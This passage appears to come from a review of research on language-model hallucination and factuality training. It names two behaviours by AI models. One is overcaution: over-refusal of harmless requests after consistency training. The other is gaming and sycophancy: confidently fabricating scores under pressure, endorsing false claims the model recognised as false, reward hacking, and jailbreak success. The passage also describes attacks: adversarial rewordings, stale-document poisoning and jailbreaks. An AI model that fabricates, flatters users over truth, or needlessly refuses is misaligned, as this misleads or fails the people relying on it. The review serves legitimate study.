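Even so, a model that responds to "Cerulean" much as it does to "Unknown" is reacting partly to the format of the question. Fine-tuning seems to contribute to this. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the smaller instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than versions without that training, although the gap largely closed in the bigger models. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning has this effect because, like R-Tuning, it gives the same "I don't know" label to questions that nobody can answer and questions that are merely too hard for the model.

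### Inside the decision to answer

Behavior alone can't show whether a fabricating model lacks a warning signal or has one that it doesn't use. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the signal inside ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. The researchers separated tokens that begin a refusal, such as the start of "I don't know", from all others, and calculated:

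margin = highest score for an answering token − highest score for an abstaining token

A positive margin favors answering, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models had relevant information. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

To find where the margin comes from, the researchers measured how much each part of the model raises or lowers it. Each layer has attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the prompt, and a further processing block. Their effects can be measured separately because the scores depend on the sum of all their outputs.

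The researchers put an adjustable gate on every part of the model and left its weights unchanged. They first set the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated this while pushing all the gates open, and again while pushing them all closed. Parts whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering, and parts whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open promote abstention. A median of only 5.2% of parts met either condition, and the researchers call these parts the commit-abstain circuit.

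The parts that favour answering tend to lie in earlier layers, and the push towards answering built up through about the first 80% of the layers whether a model correctly abstained or answered wrongly. The parts that favour abstaining acted mostly after that. When a model fabricated, their effect came too late or was too weak to reverse the margin in favour of answering.

Two interventions tested whether these parts affect the decision. Removing the abstaining parts switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way, but hardly changed how well the margin ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones. Removing the answering parts worsened that ranking much more than removing the abstaining parts did, and also more than removing random parts did. So the "answering" parts seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, which makes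 their name a little misleading.

The researchers also multiplied the outputs of each group. Increasing the outputs of the abstaining parts up to threefold cut wrongful answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised wrongful abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The two changes are nearly equal in size, much like the effect of raising a threshold for answering. Training that acted mainly by strengthening these parts would make a model decline more without making it better at choosing when to decline.

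Nguyen and colleagues made better use of the same signals by training a small separate network to decide whether to answer, using the individual contributions of the circuit's parts instead of their sum. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the sign of the margin, and wrongful abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two unfamiliar question sets, it still beat the margin for all 12 models tested, by 6.9 points on average. Models therefore contain information about their limits that they don't fully use, and the argument for better rewards depends on this.

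None of the ten models was trained with the stated purpose of improving factuality, and the researchers didn't compare models before and after such training. They also studied only questions without a supported answer, not ordinary errors on answerable ones. Their results show that training could improve models' ability to recognize when a question has no supported answer, but not that TruthRL or any other method does so.

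### Training on the model's own signal

An, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to teach that recognition directly in *Purging the Gray Zone*. R-Tuning can label a lucky guess as knowledge. An and colleagues instead trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether the model will answer correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and the two groups overlap near that boundary, in what the researchers call the gray zone.

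Their method, GeoDe, keeps only the 25% of training questions farthest from this boundary. It trains the model to answer those on the known side and to say "I don't know" to those on the unknown side. The researchers trained Llama3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested it on TriviaQA and three other sets. Their reliability score combines how well a model answers questions it knew before training with how well it declines the rest, so a model that declines everything scores zero.

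| Method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 48.8 | 58.7 | 10.4 | 23.8 |
| R-Tuning | 74.4 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 25.4 |
| GeoDe | 77.1 | 64.0 | 68.3 | 30.7 |

R-Tuning's large advantage over a simple instruction disappeared on Natural Questions, which consists of search-engine queries, and nearly disappeared on SimpleQA. GeoDe kept an advantage on all four sets. With Qwen3-8B, GeoDe beat R-Tuning by 0.5 to 2.9 points, so cleaner labels help modestly.

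These tests use new questions rather than reworded versions of the same question. This matters for GeoDe because it discards the gray zone, where a reworded question could easily fall. The model would have to extend what it learned from clear cases to an unclear one. That may work, since clear examples from each side can define a boundary well, but we can't tell from scores on new question sets.

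### The experiment that would decide it

A brief search found no study that ran the same optimised attack on a model before and after factuality training. Wei and colleagues compared results before and after training but did not use an attack. Sharma and colleagues and Liang and colleagues ran attacks but did not make that comparison.

Running an existing attack before and after factuality training could miss some of the training's benefit. Sharma and colleagues' attack success rate counts only questions that a model answered faithfully in their original wording. This isolates the harm done by an attack, but factuality training mostly helps with questions that the model used to get wrong. If training made the model decline those questions instead, however they were worded, the attack success rate would not reflect the improvement.

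A decisive experiment could instead proceed as follows:

1. Take an open-weight model such as Llama-3.1-8B and train separate copies with R-Tuning, TruthRL and a reward for accuracy alone.
2. Add a control that only declines more often. This would be the untrained model with a fixed bonus added to the scores of its abstaining tokens, set so that it abstains on clean prompts as often as the TruthRL copy.
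3. Ask every model the same 1,000 or more questions, including many that the untrained model gets wrong, and let it answer freely or decline.
4. Run a new search for equivalent rewordings against each model, with the same number of attempts. The search should reward false answers and give no credit for making a model abstain.
5. Have people check that the successful rewordings keep the original meaning, then report correct, abstained and hallucinated answers for both wordings.

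The comparison with the control matters most. Suppose TruthRL and the control both abstain on 30% of clean questions. If they fabricate equally often under attack and keep equally many correct answers, TruthRL's robustness comes only from a higher threshold for answering. If TruthRL fabricates less without losing more correct answers, it has learned to choose better when to decline, and that ability holds when questions are reworded. A test of 1,000 questions would have a margin of error of about four percentage points on a difference like TruthRL's, compared with 12 for the 103 comparison questions.

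Nguyen and colleagues' margin could then help explain the result. If training only raised the model's threshold for answering, the margin would fall by a similar amount on all questions, so the ranking of answerable questions above unanswerable ones would stay the same. Better recognition of what the model knows would improve that ranking. If the ranking improved on clean prompts but collapsed on the reworded ones, the model would have learned to recognise its limits only in familiar wording.

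## What happens under pressure, false claims and long conversations?

Companies seldom disclose the full mixture of data and rewards used to train a deployed chatbot. Tests of these models can therefore show how they behave when a user presses them, misleads them or keeps a conversation going, but not which training method caused that behavior. Most of the tests also covered only finished models, so they can't be used to calculate a retained gain. They can still show whether a model that fabricates little on clean prompts also fabricates little under these conditions.

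### Seven models and a demand for a pain score

In De and Pavuluri's test, good behaviour on clean prompts did not reliably predict behaviour under pressure. Under cooperative prompts, six of the seven models declined to score at least 99% of the neutral transcripts. The seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, declined 91%, but only 58% when the prompt didn't say that abstaining was acceptable. When speakers stated their pain score aloud, all seven models extracted it about 94% of the time or more.

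The researchers then took one neutral transcript from each of 51 speakers and tested it with the physician's demand, the intake notes and the listener's opinion. They worded each kind of pressure three ways, so every model gave 153 replies to each kind. Scores in the table count as confident if their stated confidence is 0.7 or higher.

| Model | Declined, clean prompts | Declined, physician's demand (range across wordings) | Confident score, physician's demand | Confident score, listener's opinion |
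|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 15% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 53% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 declined at least 90% of the time under every wording of the physician's demand. For Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, how often they declined varied by more than 70 percentage points between wordings of the same demand. A tester using only one wording could have judged GPT-5.2 very robust or very fragile, depending on the wording.

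De and Pavuluri's conclusion that confident fabrication is specific to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B holds for the physician's demand but not for the listener's opinion. After hearing that opinion, GPT-4o mini gave a confident score in 42% of trials, four times as often as Gemini. The conclusion also depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as confident. When GPT-4o mini gave the physician a number, its stated confidence averaged 0.63, so a slightly lower cut-off would have counted more of its answers as confident. The intake notes had the weakest effect, with no model giving a confident score in more than 16% of trials.

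Some confident scores seem to come from irrelevant details. When the physician demanded a score, the transcript "10 inches" received a pain score of 10 with a stated confidence of 1.0, apparently because of the number. A sentence about opening a crate without breaking the glass received a 2. Model size doesn't fully explain which models fabricated, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is also small and never gave the physician a confident score.

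### Whether a forced guess is a failure

GPT-5.2's failure rate under the physician's demand, which forbids declining, is 43% if guesses marked as uncertain count as fabrications and 1% if they don't.

It is reasonable to call such a guess compliance, because the user asked for a best estimate, got one, and could see from the stated confidence that it was unreliable. Kalai and colleagues want models to guess when their instructions call for it. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, take a similar approach to scoring models on 3,000 questions chosen because the models are unlikely to know the answers. Their restraint score treats a qualified answer the same as an abstention, and they give the most weight to avoiding unqualified falsehoods. They acknowledge that this weighting reflects their own judgement about which errors do the most harm,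 and that a hospital or a court might weigh them differently.

GPT-5.2's guesses were reasonable. In a follow-up that varied the patient's described race, it always gave a 1, the lowest score on the scale, when forced to score. That is also the most common score in the recordings (46.9% of them). GPT-5.2's average stated confidence was 0.27, which doesn't overstate the chance that a guess of 1 is right.

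One reason to call the score a fabrication is that the transcript doesn't support any number. A low score isn't a safe default either, because a patient in severe pain whose record shows a 1 may wait longer for treatment. The reply form had separate fields for the score and the confidence, so hospital software might copy the score into a patient's record without the confidence. Declining was also possible, contrary to the prompt, because the form still had a field for abstaining, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used in 97% of trials despite the same demand.

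Stated confidence may also be too unreliable to excuse a guess. Şenol and colleagues asked 14 models to rate their confidence after each reply, and to give 0 if they hadn't answered. The models followed this instruction in 7% to 80% of their abstentions, with a median of 36%. Two Claude models often gave about 0.95 instead, perhaps rating their confidence in the decision to abstain. If the same number can mean different things for different models, one cut-off for all seven of De and Pavuluri's models may misclassify some of them.

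Which side is right depends on how the reply is used. If a person reads the score and the confidence together, the guess is an honest answer of little value. If software keeps only the score, the guess has the same effect as a fabrication. Training that turned confident fabrications into marked guesses would therefore be an improvement only when the confidence is read along with the score. A test of factuality training should report abstentions, marked guesses and confident answers separately.

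Testers can also avoid much of the dispute by using pressure that leaves the model free to decline. The listener's opinion was followed only by a question about what number the model would give, so Llama 3.1 8B's 99% and GPT-4o mini's 42% are harder to excuse as obedience. The task instructions were also to judge from the transcript alone. A model might still reasonably treat the opinion as weak evidence, because the listener had heard the voice, which carries some information about pain, but weak evidence wouldn't justify high confidence.

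### Agreeing with falsehoods the model can recognise

The pain scores test whether a model admits that it has no evidence, while a false claim from a user can test whether it uses the evidence it has. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) presents HAUNT, a three-step method for testing models with false claims, and applies it to 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels.

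First, a model writes two true and two false statements about the plot of each work. Next, it receives the statements without their labels and judges each as true or false, or says that it doesn't know. Finally, a user names the two false scenes as favourites. For example, DeepSeek's model had invented a scene in *The Shawshank Redemption* in which Red tries to escape in a laundry truck. When the user named it as a favourite, the model called it "gut-wrenching" and explained why it mattered to the film.

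| Model | Own film statements judged correctly | Own false scenes accepted in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | very few |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own statements slightly more accurately than Claude Opus 4 did, yet accepted far more of the false scenes, so differences in knowledge can't explain these results. Dutta and colleagues describe Gemini and DeepSeek as sycophantic, meaning that they favour pleasing the user over being accurate. Gemini's replies were full of phrases such as "great pick" and "fantastic choice".

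The acceptance rates cover every false scene, including some that the model hadn't identified as false in the second step, but those scenes can explain only a small part of the rates. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to judge 6.4% of its statements correctly, counting replies of "I don't know". Half of the statements were false scenes, so even if all the failures were on false scenes, they would make up 12.7% of them. Gemini accepted 58.7% of the false scenes in conversation, so at least 46% of all false scenes were ones it had called false and then accepted. The same calculation for DeepSeek also gives about 46%.

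This matters for the argument about rewards because a better internal signal of what is true helps only if the model acts on it. Gemini and DeepSeek had a fairly accurate signal, but a friendly remark was enough to override it. If a user misremembered a film, Claude or GPT-5 would probably correct them, while Gemini or DeepSeek would probably confirm the mistake and elaborate on it.

Without an independent answer key, the method cannot rule out that a statement a model wrote as a falsehood happens to be true, in which case agreeing with it would be right. Human checks of a few examples and the strong agreement between models in the second step suggest that this is uncommon. The results also come from only two subjects. When Dutta and colleagues tried 162 of the most-cited scientific papers, the models resisted false claims well, but the training data must discuss these papers at length.

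### Resistance or reluctance to agree

A vaguer question produced much worse results from some of the same models. After a short exchange about a film, the user asked "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?" and, in a second message, repeated that they meant an explicit reference. On average, 12 models confirmed a reference for 41% of films after the first message and 53% after either message, although only about 12% of the films mention Hitler. GPT-5 confirmed a reference for 68% of films, compared with 13% for false scenes that it had written itself.

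A likely reason is that a specific false scene contradicts something in the plot. A model that correctly recalls the ending of *The Shawshank Redemption* can reject a scene in which the police recapture Andy. It would need to be confident about every line of dialogue to reject a claim that the film refers to Hitler, because a character could mention him in passing.

Some films do mention Hitler, so this test can also show whether a model that resists false claims recognises true ones. Dutta and colleagues checked the dialogue for words such as "Hitler" and "Nazi" and reported each model's precision (the share of its confirmations that were right) and recall (the share of real references it confirmed). We can use these figures to calculate how often each model confirmed a reference that wasn't there.

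| Model | Confirmed, films with a reference | Confirmed, films without one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 77% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 65% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96% | 75% |

Claude Opus 4 accepted very few false references, but it also failed to confirm 70% of the real ones, so part of its resistance is a general reluctance to agree, much like a raised threshold for answering. Grok 4 was wrong more often than Claude on films with no reference, but it accepted real references at a rate 43 points higher than false ones, compared with 23 points for Claude. Reluctance may still be the better policy here, since users lose little when a model fails to recall a line of dialogue. It could do more harm when users are usually right, such as when patients report symptoms.

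Newer models weren't always more resistant to this kind of error. GPT-4o confirmed a reference in 55% of films, GPT-4.1 in 74% and GPT-5 in 68%. Among the three versions of Google's Flash model tested, the oldest was the least suggestible.

False claims can also come from documents. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 92–100% of questions correctly from memory, but a single outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. Larger models were no more resistant than smaller ones. In work on clinical decision support, Omar, Sorin and colleagues likewise describe language models as "highly vulnerable" to adversarial hallucination attacks.

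An answer copied from an outdated document is false but supported by its source, so it would count as a success on FaithEval. A model that relies on its documents will repeat their errors, but relying on its memory instead would make it ignore their corrections. More factuality training can't resolve this conflict by itself, since the model also needs some way to judge whether the document or its memory is more recent or reliable.

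### Conversations that build on earlier answers

A long conversation can lead a model to make errors even without pressure or false claims from the user, because the model's earlier mistakes become part of the prompt. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question on the first three subjects came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

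To grade the answers, a program extracted individual claims with their citations, found the cited sources and read the full text where possible. A claim counted as hallucinated if its source didn't exist or didn't support it. Checking for support catches errors that a reader could easily miss. In one example, the model correctly named the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

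| Model | Legal cases | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 46.9% | 87.3% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

On research questions, web search cut the share of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims with a missing or incorrect source from 28.1% to 6.4%. But the cited source still didn't support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues think these unsupported claims are partly due to the models being unable to open PDF files, which contain most papers' details. The grader agreed with human annotators on 88% of these judgements, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%, so grading errors can't explain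 rates this high.

Hallucinations became more common in later turns for legal, research and medical questions. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models build on their own mistakes, since 3–20% of the incorrect references in the first turn appeared again later. Harder questions may also contribute, because follow-ups can ask for more detail than opening questions. Hallucinations became less common in programming, where conversations tended to narrow from a broad request to one specific fix. Asking the same follow-up questions in a fresh conversation would separate the effect of earlier mistakes from that of harder questions.

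University of Arizona News' *Study* describes research on long conversations in which users repeated false statements to seven older models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so the answer a user ended up with depended on when they stopped. But four of the models corrected all their errors when given a second chance. All seven were more susceptible to false statements about obscure topics.

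Fan and colleagues found the same weakness in a separate test with 350 short questions. Models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that the researchers had invented, but tended to guess about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure real items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. If so, tests that use only invented names will overstate how reliably a model declines questions it can't answer.

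Models don't reliably decline to answer even when a question is about an invented name. Şenol and colleagues found that models differed more on questions about fabricated people, places and works than on any other kind they tested, with scores from 0.11 to 0.93 on a scale of 0 to 1. They excluded replies that used step-by-step reasoning, which may partly explain the low scores. Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 abstained more often when it reasoned.

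### Why published hallucination rates disagree

HalluHard and AA-Omniscience both publish a "hallucination rate", but the rates have different denominators. For most subjects, HalluHard divides hallucinated claims by all the claims it could check. A refusal contains no claims, so it doesn't enter the calculation. A model that declined nine questions and answered the tenth with a single false claim would have a rate of 100%.

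For programming, HalluHard instead measures the share of responses that contain at least one invented package, function or argument. A longer response has more chances to fail. If each function call had an independent 3% chance of being invented, a response with ten calls would have a 26% chance of containing at least one invented call. HalluHard's overall score averages the results for the four subjects, so it mixes rates per claim with a rate per response.

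AA-Omniscience, a test of short factual questions, leaves correct answers out of the denominator of its hallucination rate, so a model that answered 99 questions correctly and one incorrectly would also have a rate of 100%. The two benchmarks can give very different results for the same model, as they do for GPT-5, though it was tested with different reasoning settings.

| Measure | What it divides by | GPT-5's rate |
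|---|---|---|
| HalluHard average | Claims in long answers, or whole responses for programming | 64.8% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Questions not answered correctly | 81% |
| AA-Omniscience, recalculated | All questions | 49% |

The last figure comes from Jackson and colleagues' report that GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, or 49% of all questions. The three rates are equally correct but measure different things. The first describes how much of a long answer a reader should distrust, the second how the model behaves when it doesn't have the answer, and the third how often someone who asks a question gets a false reply.

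Newer models do much better on the third measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Since the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, about 12% of its answers were wrong. The remaining 9% were abstentions or partial answers. By the benchmark's definition, its hallucination rate would be 12 / 21, or about 57%, though rounding in the published figures could shift this by several points.

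| Model and version of the test | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), original version | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max), v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

The two versions aren't directly comparable. But v1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the difference probably understates the progress. Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 did because it gives many more correct ones, not because it abstains more. When it lacks the correct answer, it states a wrong one more than half the time. An attack that hindered its recall could therefore bring back many fabrications.

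Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, at 4%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it almost always abstains or answers partially, so it can be wrong on at most 4% of all questions. A low rate doesn't require a strong model, since the very small LFM3-1.7B comes third with 8%. The rate also doesn't show how Gemini 4 Carbon would respond to a physician's demand or a false claim, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had a perfect record on clean prompts but not when faced with the physician's demand.

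### Which weaknesses have faded

Many of the models in these studies are out of date, and newer models may not share their weaknesses. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each effect and called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of that period. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, eight had persisted and three had strengthened.

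Older findings about invented references are out of date. In a 2023 study, 55% of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews didn't exist. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely made up a citation. Because the prompts were the same, this shows real progress, but it doesn't show how much of it came from factuality training. The comparison also covers only whether the cited works exist, so it would miss the more common error in HalluHard, which is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim.

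Newer models no longer tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, and several other findings about sycophancy and deception no longer hold either. But the tendency to praise whatever the user prefers has grown stronger. In HAUNT's favourite-scene prompts, the user expresses a preference and makes a false claim in the same sentence, so a newer model might correct the claim, as the first trend suggests, or praise the choice, as the second does. Researchers could find out by running HAUNT on current models. They wouldn't need a new answer key, because the models would write their own false scenes.

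Models still fabricate information about specialised subjects and invent software packages that don't exist, but less than they used to. Queen and Zou also caution that a finding can stop holding in the overall trend while the effect remains strong in individual models.

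## Can models be trained against the attacks, and does the training last?

Developers can train a model on hostile prompts rather than rely on training with plain questions to carry over. Before-and-after tests show that this makes models less likely to adopt a user's false suggestion and, to a lesser extent, to make unsupported claims. There is less evidence on whether the trained models would resist hostile prompts found in a new search, or keep what they learned after further fine-tuning.

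### Adding attacks to the training data

Adversarial training adds successful attacks to the training data, each paired with the response the model should have given. Write S(x) for the prompts an attacker may use in place of question x, and y for the right response. Training then looks for weights that minimise:

average over questions of [ max over x′ in S(x) of −log p(y | x′) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging wording, and the outer average is ordinary fine-tuning on whatever that search finds. Each round of training changes the model, so the developer has to repeat the search on the new version. With an attack like SECA, which may try 270 rewordings of a single question, this quickly takes a lot of computation. A method called FreeLB needs less because it makes a few small changes to the numbers that represent the words instead of searching for new words.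 The altered numbers may not match any sentence a user could type.

For factuality, the right response to train on depends on whether the model can normally answer the question. A reworded algebra problem that the model can normally solve should be paired with its solution, and the physician's demand for a pain score with an abstention. Pairing every attack with "I don't know" would teach the model to decline anything oddly worded. If every attack were paired with the correct answer instead, the model would learn to respond to questions whose answers it hasn't learned, which is the problem R-Tuning tries to solve.

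In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined factuality training with two other defences. They used a version of Llama 3 8B trained with R-Tuning, an entropy check like Yao and colleagues', and a method that removes the dominant direction from the model's internal representations. A small network chose between the three or weighted their outputs. Under attacks that swapped in synonyms or introduced typing errors, the combined system improved accuracy by up to 64.92% and cut the attack success rate by up to 62.27%. These figures are best cases for the whole system, so they don't show how much of R-Tuning's benefit survived. But the combination did better than any single defence, which suggests that the three fail on partly different prompts.

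### Matching the reply to the plain question

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a pressured prompt as it responds to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the plain prompt. Fine-tuning then makes that same reply, y, more likely after the pressured prompt:

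Loss = −log p(y | pressured prompt)

This training needs no answer key. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to score any of the neutral transcripts when asked plainly, so a developer could use those refusals as the target responses for when the physician demands a score.

The second version, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the model's internal state. If h is the list of numbers the model computes at a given layer and token, training minimises:

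Loss = average of ‖h(pressured prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²

Here h₀ comes from the model before training and stays fixed. The average covers every layer, but only the final tokens that both prompts share, because the text that adds pressure has no counterpart in the plain prompt. To check that the idea could work, the researchers copied the internal state from a plain prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the pressured one. The model then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

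Researchers trained five models on questions in which the user favours a wrong option, then tested them on MMLU questions with wrong suggestions added. The table shows how often each model avoided the suggested answer.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
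| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The Gemma models improved by roughly 10 to 15 points. Gemini, which started out more resistant, gained about three points from BCT and almost nothing from ACT. BCT changed accuracy on the plain questions by less than two points for every model. But when the researchers trained Gemini on replies from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini's accuracy on plain questions fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. This result, like Wei and colleagues' result with outdated labels, is a reason to take training targets from the current model.

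Irpan and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which disguise harmful requests to get a model to answer them. On one test set, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9%. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that look harmful, with its answer rate on one set falling from 98.1% to 73.1%. ACT only cut the jailbreak success rate to 52.2%, but Gemini still answered 95.2% of those harmless requests. The researchers expect that adding harmless examples to the training data would reduce the unnecessary refusals.

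Neither test measures hallucination. The sycophancy questions always have a correct option and give the model no way to decline, and the jailbreak tests measure whether a model helps with something harmful, not whether its statements are true. The tests are still relevant because a factual model needs to keep a correct answer when the user disagrees and continue to decline when a prompt pushes for a reply. The harmless requests that Gemini stopped answering also resemble the correct answers that models lose when they learn to abstain.

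### Making a model consistently wrong

Even perfect consistency training can only make a model as accurate under pressure as it is on plain questions. Suppose that after factuality training, a model fabricates on 20% of plain questions and 60% of pressured ones. Consistency training could bring the 60% down to 20%, but it doesn't train the model to correct the fabrications that remain.

Those fabrications could also become harder to catch. Kalai and colleagues' check for inconsistent answers works only because fabrications tend to vary. A model trained to be consistent might pass the check by giving the same wrong answer every time.

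Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make a model "consistently unsafe". For the jailbreak training, they kept only requests that the model refused when asked plainly. A developer could keep only plain questions that the model answers correctly or rightly declines, but this would require an answer key, and much of the method's appeal is that it doesn't need one.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested the risk directly. They fine-tuned open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 models, each with one of four faults, and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. The training generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice leads to harmful behaviour more widely.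 But every method made sycophancy worse more often than better, with only 12% to 42% of runs showing an improvement. These percentages don't measure how large the changes were.

The sycophancy result seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, who used two of the same methods. The difference may come from the starting models. Irpan and colleagues began with ordinary chat models, while Africa and Mani began with models trained on examples that always confirmed a user's arithmetic, so these models already agreed consistently. Africa and Mani argue that consistency training tends to remove faults that depend on a prompt's wording and to strengthen faults that are stable.

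They also prove a result about methods that sample several replies and train on the one with the highest score. This makes bad replies more common if higher-scoring replies are more likely to be bad, and less common if they are less likely to be. In an invented example, a model fabricates in 30% of its replies and abstains in the rest, and the method keeps the best of three:

If fabrications always score higher: 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the kept replies are fabrications

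If abstentions always score higher: 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the kept replies are fabrications

A score based on the probability the model assigns to its own words could favor either fabrication or abstention, depending on which the model produces more fluently. In the experiments, however, selection explained only part of the changes. Fine-tuning on the model's own replies without selection accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults.

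Hallucination was not among the four faults. If the same pattern holds for it, consistency training would help most with fabrications that change from one attempt to the next, and least with common misconceptions, which a model may repeat however the question is worded.

### Letting AI agents look for a training method

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. Two of these are close to fabrication: making claims that a supplied source doesn't support, and answering confidently instead of signalling uncertainty.

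For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received the model's scores on several tests. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used test data. The researchers used another test, which the agents never saw, to check whether the improvement carried over.

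The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The untrained Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.577 on RAGTruth, a test of faithfulness to a source, so closing 40% of that gap would raise its score to about 0.75. They combined the results of the tests for each behaviour with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the score on any one test doesn't improve.

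| | Unsupported claims | Concealed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Llama-3.2-3B | Olmo-3-7B |
| Gap closed on the tests that guided the agents | 40% | 39% |
| Held-out test | Checking summaries against their sources | Uncertainty on science questions |
| Larger model for the same method | Llama 8B | Phi 14B |

The gap figures come from the study's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They are probably a little high, because each comes from the best of 170 or more attempts. The held-out results are better evidence. For all ten behaviours, the leading method beat the untrained model on the held-out test, and the method chosen for further testing also improved the larger model. The charts of these results have no printed values, so the direction of the improvement is clearer than its size.

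The researchers then used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model plays a user and tries to draw out a particular behaviour over several turns. In this study, the same model also scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. They ran conversations of one, three and five turns and report that the trained models did better than the untrained ones in "almost every" case. They don't name the exceptions, which could involve either of the two behaviours. An appendix describes the trained models as "at or below the baseline", which suggests that any exceptions were ties.

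These comparisons are of models under pressure before and after training, but they can't show how much of the gain was retained, because the benchmarks and the audits use different scales. The method for unsupported claims was one of five that lowered instruction-following scores by 9.5 to 12 points, although Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities. These methods passed the capability check because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

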